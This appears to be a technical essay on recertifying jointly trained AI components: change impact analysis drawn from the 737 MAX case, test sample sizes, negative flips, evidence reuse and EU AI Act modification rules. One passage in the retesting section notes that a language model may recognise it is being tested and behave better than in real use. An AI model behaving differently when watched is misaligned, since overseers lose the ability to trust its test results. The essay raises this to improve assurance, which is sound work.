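Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues describe system integration failures as primary contributors. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor reported the wrong angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. During flight testing, Boeing extended the function to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of about 0.6. A wrong sensor reading could then have a much larger effect.

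The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, reported in 2019 that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety analyses as MCAS changed. The documents Boeing submitted to the FAA also did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the extension to lower speeds, but key certification engineers said they did not. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, but had not included the faulty sensor reading or the several cockpit alerts that came with it.

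These investigations don't show that the missing updates alone caused the crashes. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including a wrongly calibrated sensor and gaps in the maintenance records. An updated analysis might not have changed the design either, if it had kept Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the problem quickly. A change impact analysis therefore has to examine the assumptions behind old evidence as well as the links to it.

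### Effects that are still undetermined

In 2020 Congress passed a law on aircraft certification in response to the crashes, and in 2024 the FAA set up an advisory committee on changed aircraft. The FAA Changed Product Rule ARC's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) proposes a more detailed way to find what a change affects. The FAA has not adopted this advice as policy.

The committee would sort every part and function into directly affected, indirectly affected, undetermined and unaffected. For example, if a company fits a new wing, the wing is directly affected. The section of fuselage that holds the wing is indirectly affected, because it now carries different loads. The fuselage farther forward and aft is undetermined until engineers measure the strain there. If the strain has not changed, that section is unaffected and its old evidence is still valid. If the strain has changed, they add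 the section to the affected area and measure farther along.

The final certification plan must classify every part as affected or unaffected. A part counts as affected if the company doesn't investigate it or if the results are inconclusive. The committee acknowledges that in many complex systems, showing that conditions haven't changed would take about as much work as repeating the original tests. Parts for which this is true also count as affected.

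A company can reuse old test data to show that an affected part complies if the original tests had enough margin to cover the new conditions. The part still counts as affected, because someone has to argue that the margin is enough. The committee also wants companies to decide what is affected before they consider cost. International regulators had objected to an earlier proposal that combined the two questions.

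Some safety requirements extend the affected area beyond the parts that were changed. Replacing one cockpit display physically changes only the display, its bracket and its wiring. But a failure of the new display could mislead the crew about another system, so the analysis has to include every system that contributes to the same failure. C's planner is connected in this way to the detector, the brakes and any independent path checker.

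### A procedure for jointly trained products

C can adapt these methods to joint training in six steps:

1. Compare the parameter files. C computes a digital fingerprint of each component's parameters and settings, and compares it with the fingerprint of the baseline version. If they differ, the component is modified, however small the difference.
2. Map where the training signal went. C draws an arrow from each loss or reward to every component it could change. It then draws arrows from each changed component to everything that uses its output. These should include effects that pass through the road, since a new planner changes where the car goes and what the camera sees. If a file changed and no training arrow reaches it, the map is incomplete.
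3. List the new data and objectives. C records which recordings it trained on, what each part of the loss rewarded, and which certified properties the loss left out. If the recordings include some of Vendor A's test encounters, the detector may have learned those particular encounters, so repeating Vendor A's test would prove little.
4. Classify each component as unmodified and unaffected, affected, modified or new. C can use "undetermined" while it investigates, but must treat anything it can't resolve as affected.
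5. Trace each safety claim to its evidence, and mark each item keep, repeat or replace. "Keep" means that the result still describes the component and its conditions. "Repeat" means that the same test will work on the new version. "Replace" means that the old test can no longer support the claim, for instance because its recordings have leaked into the training data.
6. Reopen the hazard analysis. C asks whether any failure has become more likely or more harmful, and whether a new kind of failure is possible.

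The last step is necessary even if every component passes its old tests. Suppose C's original planner always braked for pedestrians, but joint training has taught it to steer around some of them. The detector still produces at most one false alarm per hour, as its certificate states, but a false alarm that used to cause unnecessary braking can now send the car into the next lane. As with MCAS, the same sensor error has become more dangerous because the function that uses the sensor's output can do more.

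The difference between "repeat" and "replace" has a parallel in the advisory committee's work. The committee proposes that a change invalidates the assumptions behind an aircraft's certification when it alters the hazards so much that the original methods of showing compliance no longer work. One of its examples is making a piloted aircraft autonomous. Repeating the old tests would not be enough, because they were designed for piloted aircraft. Whether such a change also makes a retrained AI product legally new is a separate question.

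### Three training choices for the same car

C's decisions depend on what it trained. The table compares training both models, training only the detector, and freezing both while training a new module that smooths the detector's positions before the planner receives them.

| Item | Both trained | Only the detector trained | Both frozen, new module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category of the detector | Modified | Modified | Undetermined at first |
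| Category of the planner | Modified | Affected | Affected |
| Category of the module | – | – | New |
| Camera's vibration test | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Detector's miss rate | Repeat | Repeat | Keep if the driving conditions still match |
| Detector's response to a frozen image | Repeat | Repeat | Keep, and test that the module passes it on |
| Planner's failure rate | Replace | Replace, or recalculate from old results | Replace, or recalculate from old results |
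| Share of inputs in the planner's tested range | Replace | Repeat | Repeat, using the module's output |
| Tests of the whole car | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Hazard analysis | Reopen | Reopen | Reopen |

When C trains both models, it can repeat Vendor A's detector test if it didn't train on the test recordings. Vendor B's planner test is harder to reuse because it supplies inputs in the originally agreed form. If the detector now reports distances 20% too long and the planner corrects for this, the planner may fail Vendor B's test and still drive well with the new detector. It could also pass that test and fail on inputs the new detector produces. C should therefore test the planner on the new detector's output. Running Vendor B's test as well would help C find out whether the values passed between the models still mean what was originally agreed. The old "tested range" applied to the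 old planner, so C has to establish a new one before measuring how many inputs fall inside it.

When C trains only the detector, Vendor B's result is still true of the planner, but the mix of inputs has changed. If Vendor B reported separate failure rates for steady and jumping positions, C can measure how often positions now jump and recalculate the overall rate without retesting the planner. In the earlier example the recalculated rate was about 1 in 480, so C would know that the planner exceeds its certified limit. The calculation assumes that the new steady and jumping positions are no harder for the planner than those in Vendor B's tests. If Vendor B reported only the overall rate, C has to test the planner again.

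C keeps the most evidence when it freezes both models and adds a module. The detector's file is unchanged, but smoother positions may lead the planner to take different paths, so the detector's surroundings are undetermined. C can compare speed, light, distance and the share of partly hidden pedestrians before and after the change. If these stay within Vendor A's conditions and the mix of encounters is no harder, C can keep using the miss rate. A large increase in partly hidden pedestrians would make the detector an affected component, and C would need Vendor A's results for such pedestrians or a new test.

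The module also needs its own evidence. Under Vendor A's certificate, a pedestrian is missed if the detector doesn't report them within half a second. If the module holds each new report for another 0.2 seconds to confirm it, the report may take 0.7 seconds to reach the planner. At 50 km/h, the car travels nearly 3 metres in the extra 0.2 seconds. The detector still meets its certificate, but the delay may break an assumption on which Vendor B's certificate depends.

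In all three cases, a path checker outside the training is also affected, because the car may propose paths it never proposed before. The brakes may be affected too if the car now brakes later and harder, so C should check whether they still stay within their temperature limits.

### Why tracing works less well inside a model

The procedure traces changes between components. Q can also trace changes within its fuel software, but C can't do this within the detector, because a training run may change every parameter and most parameters affect many different outputs.

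For a small update, the change in the detector's confidence about one pedestrian is approximately the sum of the effects of all the parameter changes:

change in confidence ≈ Σ (∂confidence/∂aᵢ) · Δaᵢ.

Here Δaᵢ is the change in parameter i, and the factor before it measures how strongly the confidence responds to that parameter. Suppose the detector has 40 million parameters, and each change shifts the confidence by only 0.00000001. If the shifts go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.00006. If they all go down, the total is 0.4. The detector's confidence in a pedestrian could then fall from 0.80 to 0.40, below the reporting threshold of 0.50. No single parameter would be responsible, so looking through the 40 million tiny changes wouldn't reveal the problem. It isn't safe to assume that the shifts will cancel, because training adjusts the parameters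 together to lower the loss.

If C linked each parameter to every claim that depends on it, nearly every claim about the detector would be linked to nearly every parameter. C would then have to recheck every claim about the detector's behaviour after any update, which is a reasonable default. Tracing is still useful for showing that an update didn't reach the camera hardware or another model.

There are exceptions when the model's design separates its functions. Suppose one network computes image features, and two separate output parts use them to find pedestrians and traffic lights. If C trains only the pedestrian part and the rest of the file is identical, the network produces exactly the same traffic-light reports for the same images. C can then trace the change to the pedestrian part and keep the traffic-light results, provided road conditions still match. C can't do this if training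 also changes the shared features.

### Comparing behaviour instead of parameters

C could instead run the old and new detectors on the same recordings and examine every encounter in which their reports differ. This can reveal changes that nobody predicted, and people need to label only those encounters. If most of the disagreements involve people with umbrellas, C knows where to test further.

Comparing behaviour is much less reliable for showing that something hasn't changed. Engineers who measure strain along a fuselage can look for a boundary because loads pass from one section to the next, but a detector has no comparable layout. Unchanged reports at 20 and 30 metres don't show that reports at 25 metres are unchanged, and unchanged reports for adults don't show anything about wheelchair users. The result also depends on which behaviour C compares. Colasurdo and colleagues' damaged model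 scored almost the same on multiple-choice questions after it lost the ability to write.

Planners are harder to compare than detectors, because their choices change what happens next. If the new planner moves the car half a metre to the left, the recording no longer shows what the camera would have captured. C can compare the planners' first decisions on recorded inputs, but it needs a simulator or a test track to compare complete drives.

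C should therefore use behavioural comparison to find affected claims and decide which tests to run first. A difference is enough to reclassify a claim from "undetermined" to "affected". Finding no difference supports "unaffected" only for conditions that the recordings cover well, and the number of recordings needed for that has to be worked out statistically.

### Safety cases that update automatically

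A safety case links claims to evidence, so software could update it whenever a model changes. Requirements tools already do part of this. Jama Software's product marks every item linked to a changed requirement as suspect until a person reviews it. The company warns that a spreadsheet of links can look complete while some are out of date.

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* goes further, proposing that each safety claim become a machine-readable record with six parts: the property's identifier, a description, the way it was measured, the value, the evidence and the conditions. The evidence includes a fingerprint of the exact model tested. When developers train or combine models, rules produce new records from the old ones, and the software blocks any release that doesn't meet a set policy, as a prototype did in a case study. Zhao argues that developers who release models every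 week or every day can't use an approval process that takes years and relies on documents written by hand.

The fingerprints would help C immediately. If joint training changes the detector's file, the software can detect that Vendor A's miss rate is for a different version and withdraw it from the safety case. This needs no judgement about what the training did and prevents anyone from reusing an old result by accident.

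Creating new claims automatically is riskier, but one of Zhao's rules handles this well. When a model is trained on a dataset that passed a simple check for personal information, the rule requires a new measurement of how well the model resists attacks that try to discover what was in its training data, rather than letting the model inherit the dataset's result. For C, a similar rule would replace the claim "the old detector missed 1 in 1,000" with a request to measure the new detector.

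Other rules can overstate a system's robustness. Zhao suggests that when two models vote, the lower of their two scores could serve as a conservative estimate of their combined robustness. For scores of 0.8 and 0.6, that estimate is 0.6. But if the system is right only when both models are right, and the models never fail in the same case, the system fails in 20% + 40% = 60% of cases. Its true score is then 0.4, so the rule isn't conservative for this way of voting.

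Another example is a system that retrieves documents and uses a language model to write answers from them. Zhao treats the system as "truthful" if the documents are accurate and the retriever finds the right ones often enough. If joint training taught the language model to ignore the documents, both checks would still pass, and the safety case would still describe the system as truthful. An automatic update would miss the problem because it can follow only the links that someone has included, and nobody linked the claim to the language model's use of the documents.

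C could therefore let software withdraw old results and request new ones, but have a person approve any rule that carries a claim over to a new version. That person should ask what joint training could change without triggering the rule.

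## Retesting the components and the whole

Integrator C now has a list of claims marked "repeat" or "replace", and each needs new results. For the detector's miss rate, C first has to decide how many pedestrian encounters would support a limit of 1 in 1,000. It can then run the retrained detector on that many encounters and count the misses.

### How many encounters C needs

If a detector misses a share p of pedestrians and the encounters are independent, the chance that it finds everyone in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. C wants a detector at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

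n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is within a limit of 1 in 1,000, C needs 2,995 encounters without a miss. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, it needs 29,956. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is 3 divided by the limit for 95% confidence, or 4.6 divided by the limit for 99% (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*).

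A test that allows no misses also rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses only 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, would still fail the 2,995-encounter test about one time in four. C can allow a few misses if it makes the test longer:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a detector missing 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
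| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 97% |

C has to choose a row before the test starts. If it sees one miss in the first 2,995 encounters and then extends the test to 4,740, a bad detector gets two chances to pass, and the risk of passing it rises above 5%.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues work through a larger test in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022). Their stop-sign detector may miss at most 2 signs in 1,000 without a warning. To show this with 99.99% confidence on 100,000 images, it must miss fewer than 149 without a warning. They also account for use outside the tested conditions, such as when a car built for German roads crosses into France. Nobody can test all such inputs, so they count every one as a failure. If these inputs make up 0.05% of use, the test must show a miss rate of at most about 1.5 in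 1,000 instead of 2.

These calculations depend on conditions that are easy to break. Ladkin and Littlewood require a constant chance of failure, a record of every failure, and a mix of test inputs identical to the mix in later use. A similar mix isn't enough, they explain, because some critical software has a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode it stops doing its normal job. Tests that don't include that combination won't reveal the problem. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software didn't depend on GPS, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

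Encounters also have to be independent. If C films 2,995 encounters on 20 drives, those from the same foggy evening will tend to succeed or fail together, so the test provides weaker evidence than 2,995 independent encounters would. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that assuming independence is sometimes still cautious. But they also found scenarios in which a record with no failures justified less confidence than a record with a few.

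A pass is also weak evidence about rare groups. If 1 encounter in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user, C's test includes about three of them. To support the same limit for wheelchair users alone, C needs 2,995 encounters with them. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often a model fails in different regions of its input space and weights each region by its expected use. With separate rates, C could recalculate the overall rate if its cars moved to a city with a different mix of encounters.

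### Rates too low to test

Testing alone can't establish the failure rates that aviation requires. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a 1 in 1 billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and one failure would be very weak evidence of the rate.

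The two NASA researchers also examined models that extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as engineers fix bugs. One model predicted that finding the last bug that needed fixing in one program would take 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs rarely, which isn't true of flight controls or a car's camera.

Combining two detectors doesn't avoid the problem. Two detectors that each miss 1 in 1,000 encounters will both miss the same encounter 1 time in a million only if their misses are independent. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't confirm independence at such low rates. To show directly that joint misses are rarer than 1 in a million, C would need about 3 million encounters without a joint miss. C can therefore test the detector's miss rate of 1 in 1,000, but a claim about deaths per hour also needs support from the car's design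 and its independent checks.

### Comparing the old and new versions

C can learn more from the same encounters by running both detectors on them. Suppose each detector misses 10 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters, but they have only 2 misses in common.

| | New detector finds the pedestrian | New detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector finds the pedestrian | 9,982 | 8 |
| Old detector misses | 8 | 2 |

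The miss rate is unchanged, yet eight of the new detector's misses are negative flips, involving people whom the old one found.

McNemar's test, the standard way to compare the two detectors, uses only the 16 encounters where they disagree. If neither detector is better overall, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. An 8 to 8 split gives no sign of a difference, while a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The test compares overall rates, so it can't show that the eight new misses are harmless. To claim with 95% confidence that the new detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians the old one found, C must test it on 29,956 encounters where the old one found the pedestrian, with no misses.

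Negative flips are common even when an update is a clear improvement. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced an older keyword search method with each of three newer retrievers, which find passages for a language model to use in its answers. Every replacement found relevant passages for more questions overall. But when each retriever could return only one passage, the replacements lost 8.6% to 37.5% of the old method's successes. With ten passages, one replacement succeeded on 2,959 of 3,452 questions, up from 1,600, but failed on 63 where the old method had succeeded. In a limited check, some of these losses also led a frozen language model downstream to answer wrongly.

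The number of flips depends on the definition of success. On questions that need several passages, the replacements lost about 2% of successes when only one relevant passage had to appear, and 12.3% to 17.3% when all of them did. Before comparing detectors, C likewise has to decide whether a report that arrives after 0.7 seconds counts as a miss.

Language models need repeated tests because they can answer the same question differently each time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. By Cacioli's measure, the newer model was reliably better on 15.3% of questions and reliably worse on 12.7%, although chance could have produced that many declines. Asking the Llama models each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes. The exact share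 is uncertain because the paper's counts for Llama don't all agree, but the case for repeating questions is sound.

C can't save much work by retesting only the encounters that were difficult for the old detector. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* reports that the old model's low confidence only partly explains which answers flip, and that the best warning sign varies with the task and the update. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model raised accuracy by 1.8 points in one small coding test, but there was no clear gain in the other trials.

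Several groups try to prevent flips during an update. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) distinguishes three approaches: merging the parameters of different versions, keeping their internal representations comparable, and preserving the old model's correct decisions. For example, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to keep the old classes well separated when a classifier learns new ones. An integrator can also set a maximum flip rate as a condition of training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) adapts this approach to models that learn to decline unanswerable questions. C would still have to count flips on encounters that it didn't use in training.

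### When old results can count

C may have thousands of successful encounters with the old detector and want to count some of them towards the new one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) advises against this. It requires test evidence to come from the same software version, and says reuse is probably infeasible for learned components because nobody can explain well enough how they work.

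Some reliability researchers allow limited reuse of evidence from the old version if they have good reason to believe the new version is no worse. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) ask an assessor for a few beliefs about the two versions, then calculate the lowest confidence in the new version's safety that is consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

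If an assessor is 90% sure that the new version is no worse, but only as a general judgement about updates of this kind, more good results from the old version can reduce confidence in the new one. The better the old version proves to be, the harder it is for the new one to match it, so the worst case is increasingly that the old version is excellent and its replacement is poor.

This doesn't happen if the assessor can justify the same 90% belief whatever the old version's true failure rate is. Adding an independent safety monitor allows this, for example, because the new system then fails only where the old one also failed. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold is similar because it can't add misses. Joint training gives no such assurance, and the eight new misses would contradict any claim that the new system fails only where the old one did.

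Even a perfect record for the old version has limited value. Let φ be the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse, r the required limit, and ε a stricter rate that the assessor already has some reason to expect. After an unlimited number of old successes and n new ones, without a failure, the confidence that the new version meets the limit is at least

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − r)ⁿ].

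With φ at 0.9, r at 1 in 1,000 and ε at 1 in 10,000, this is 90% before any new tests and 95% after about 830 tests. That is far fewer than 2,995, but the reduction comes from the assessor's beliefs, which C would have to defend.

The gain can be much smaller. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones. C could use this method for a frozen detector whose surroundings have changed. The researchers leave changes to the car's software for future work.

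C also shouldn't treat the old detector's estimated reliability as a cautious starting point for the new one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that this is too optimistic even when the new system is certainly better. Suppose the old detector was equally likely to miss 1 in 10 pedestrians or 1 in 10,000, and that training reduced a miss rate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 but left a rate of 1 in 10,000 unchanged. The new detector then finds all 100 pedestrians in a test. If C starts from the old estimates, it almost rules out the higher miss rate and expects about 1 miss in 10,000. But a detector that misses 1 in 100 passes this test 37% of the time, so C should expect about 1 miss in 360.

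### What to test at each level

A result supports a claim only at the level where C measured it. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019) describe an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a model that estimates its distance from the runway's centreline. They measure the model's error in that distance, and separately estimate the chance that the aircraft stays within a permitted distance of the line. That the aircraft won't leave the runway is a third claim. An error that alternates between left and right may do little harm, while an equally large error that always points left could steer the aircraft off the runway.

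C should start by repeating Vendor A's test on the detector alone. This is the quickest way to find abilities the detector has lost, but joint training can make the result misleading. The detector can fail because of an error that the planner has learned to correct, or pass while sending the planner hidden signals. If C uses old recordings, they show what the camera saw along the old planner's paths, which may differ from the retrained planner's.

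C should therefore also record the detector's output while the complete car is running and compare it with people's true positions. To find the source of a problem, it can run the planner twice, once on the detector's output and once on the true positions. If the car fails only with the detector's output, the detector is probably at fault. If it fails only with the true positions, the planner has adapted to the detector's errors. Subramanian and colleagues similarly gave their modular networks the correct sequence of modules, so that a mistake in choosing the sequence didn't count against the modules.

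This is harder when the models exchange embeddings. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* describes an image network in which every module's output had the same dimensions, so researchers could apply the last module, which draws a heat map, to any earlier module's output and see which part of the image that module had selected. Most products would need a tool built specifically to read the embeddings, and C would have to test that tool too.

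At the next level, C tests the whole car in simulation, on a track and on the road. The records have to show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs that mix missed dangers with false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. If a safety monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, that doesn't show the braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

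Road use can begin on a small scale. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose using the system's record of safe operation to decide how much to expand its use. This gradual approach limits the harm if the system is worse than expected.

Finally, C should deliberately make components fail. It can freeze the detector's list, delay it or delete a pedestrian from it. Suppose C deletes the pedestrian in 10,000 simulated encounters and the car hits the pedestrian in only 100, because lidar or the path checker prevents the other collisions. If the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, this suggests that such misses cause a collision in 1 encounter in 100,000. That estimate may be too low, because random deletions fall mostly in easy encounters, while real misses happen in darkness or bad weather, when other sensors may also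 work poorly. C should therefore replay the misses it has observed too. If the car hits the pedestrian in 20% of those, the estimate rises to 1 in 5,000.

### Tests that no longer measure real use

Test encounters that have leaked into the training data no longer count as evidence. Suppose 1,000 of C's 2,995 test encounters were also in the training set. Even with no misses, the other 1,995 support a limit on the miss rate of only about 1 in 666. C needs 1,000 new encounters to get back to 1 in 1,000.

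Test results can also influence the product without entering the training data. If C trains 20 candidates that are all exactly at the limit and tests each on new encounters, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Using the same recordings every time doesn't solve this, because C gradually selects versions that suit those recordings. It's safer to use one set of encounters to choose a version and another, preferably held by someone outside the development team, for the final test.

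A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it does with customers. Passing the tests, however many there are, then can't support a claim about real use. A detector can have a simpler version of this problem. If C trains and tests it on the same track, it may learn to find the track's dummies instead of people. C can make tests harder to recognise by drawing them from real use and mixing them with ordinary requests. It should also check whether failure rates in service match those in the tests.

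### Many releases and many combinations

A 5% risk of wrongly accepting one version adds up over a year of updates. Suppose C releases a version every week, and all 52 have a miss rate exactly at the limit they should be below. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so C wrongly accepts 2.6 of them on average. If C tests each version on new encounters, its chance of wrongly accepting at least one is 93%. To keep that chance below 5% for the year, C can divide the 5% by 52. Each version then needs about 6,944 encounters without a miss instead of 2,995.

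Comparing each version only with the one before can also let small declines accumulate. If C accepts any detector whose miss rate is at most 2% higher than its predecessor's, the rate could be 2.8 times the original after 52 updates. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, and reports that it happened often in simulations of simple approval rules. C should compare every release with both the previous version and the original certified version.

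Testing takes even more work when each component has several versions. Four components with three versions each can form 3⁴, or 81, different products, and testing each on 2,995 encounters would take 242,595 encounters. C could instead test nine combinations that together include every pair of versions from different components, but these might miss a failure that needs three particular versions together. For jointly trained models, it makes more sense to release only the sets that C trained and tested together, and have the car reject any other combination. With three such sets, C would have three products to test instead of 81.

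## When the law treats a retrained product as new

An integrator may need new legal approval for a retrained product even if the product passes new tests. UN and EU vehicle rules determine this for Integrator C's car, because the EU's AI Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to the laws of their own sectors. The Act applies directly to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and radio equipment, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

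Medical software is a better example here because the US also has detailed rules for retraining it. Suppose Integrator D sells hospitals a product for chest scans. A finder model from Vendor M marks possible lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. A ranker model from Vendor N uses the marks to put the most urgent scans at the top of the radiologist's list. D trains the two models together to improve the ranking. A small nodule that can wait a year to be checked doesn't change the order of the list, so the finder can lose the ability to mark such nodules while the ranking score improves.

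### Who counts as the provider

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. The European Commission's FAQ describes a model as an essential component that needs other components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. The finder and the ranker are models, and D's product is a system. The product is high-risk if EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess it, as the law does for most software that informs a diagnosis.

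Most duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, the company that develops the system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. Before the first sale, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

If Vendor M delivered only a model, D is the provider of the finished system from the start. Any joint training before the first sale is part of development, so the Act doesn't treat it as a modification, however much it changes the finder. D still needs a first assessment.

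If Vendor M already sold the finder as a complete high-risk system, Article 25 makes D its provider when D puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. A company also becomes the provider when it gives an AI system that wasn't previously high-risk a new purpose that makes it so. When D becomes the provider, Vendor M stops being the provider of that particular system, but generally has to give D the information and technical access that D can reasonably expect.

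Vendors that supply only a component must agree in writing with the provider on the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks.

Suppliers of general-purpose models must provide more specific documents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these include the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and information about its training data. None of these is a test result for a particular property, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests. Suppliers of open-source models may be exempt if their models don't pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

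### What makes a modification substantial

A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. After such a change, the provider needs a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays in the same hospital.

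Suppose D declared in its first assessment that the finder marks at least 95% of nodules wider than 6 millimetres. After an unplanned round of joint training, it marks 88%. The system's purpose is the same, but it no longer has its declared accuracy, so D probably needs a new assessment. If the finder marks 96% instead, D can argue that the change doesn't affect compliance, but it can't know this without repeating the test.

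D has to update its documents in either case. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, point out that the technical documentation must describe the system as it currently is, even after sale, and that providers must test against metrics and thresholds they defined in advance. The Act doesn't set a figure such as 95%, so much depends on the thresholds D chose.

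The Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, if the technical documentation describes both the changes and the measures that will keep the system compliant. This exemption covers systems that "continue to learn" after going on the market. D's product may or may not fit that description if D retrains it twice a year and sends hospitals a fixed version. But the definition of a substantial modification already excludes planned changes, so D has a good argument either way. The plan would have to be specific, because an assessor can't evaluate a statement that D may retrain its models from time to time.

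Locherer and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in the EU's Machinery Regulation, which requires outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour". That phrase could mean all software produced by machine learning, or only software that keeps adapting after sale. A jointly trained model that is fixed before delivery would need outside assessment only under the broader reading.

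Joint training can also change whether a component is high-risk. A lift company might use one model to count waiting passengers and shorten their wait, and another to stop the doors from closing on someone. According to Mayer Brown, under a 2026 amendment, functions that only optimise performance are not automatically high-risk if their failure creates no danger. But if joint training makes the door model rely on the passenger count, a wrong count could lead to an injury. The company should then classify the counting model again, even though its purpose has not changed.

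The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but the guidance that Mayer Brown describes in its July 2026 update covers risk classification, general-purpose models and transparency instead. Davis and colleagues conclude that it remains ambiguous when an integrator's changes trigger legal duties.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The main dates for an integrator are now:

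| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models released from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers of older general-purpose models must comply too |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as recruitment, education and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including D's |

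The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated) shows that only one such standard, for quality management, was available by October 2026. D therefore has no harmonised standard yet for testing a retrained model's accuracy.

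High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarifies who benefits from this grace period. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* warns that the amendment doesn't define how large a change must be to end it. An explanatory recital in the original Act helps a little by treating a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

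This exemption can discourage joint training. If D starts selling its product in 2027 and doesn't change the design, the high-risk rules may never apply to it. If D retrains both models in 2029 and the change is significant, D must meet all the high-risk requirements for the first time, including those unrelated to the retraining. D may then prefer to keep selling an old version even when a new one would find more nodules.

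### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

General-purpose models have their own rule on modification. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies such a model as its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

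Suppose D adds a language model that drafts reports. Its supplier used 3×10²⁴ operations to train it, and D's joint training adds 5×10²²:

5×10²² / 3×10²⁴ ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%.

The threshold, a third of the original compute, is 10²⁴ operations, 20 times what D used. D therefore doesn't become the provider of the language model, although it is still the provider of the whole product.

The answer can change if D doesn't know how much compute the supplier used. D should first try to estimate it. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens took about

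6 × 10¹¹ × 5×10¹² = 3×10²⁴ operations.

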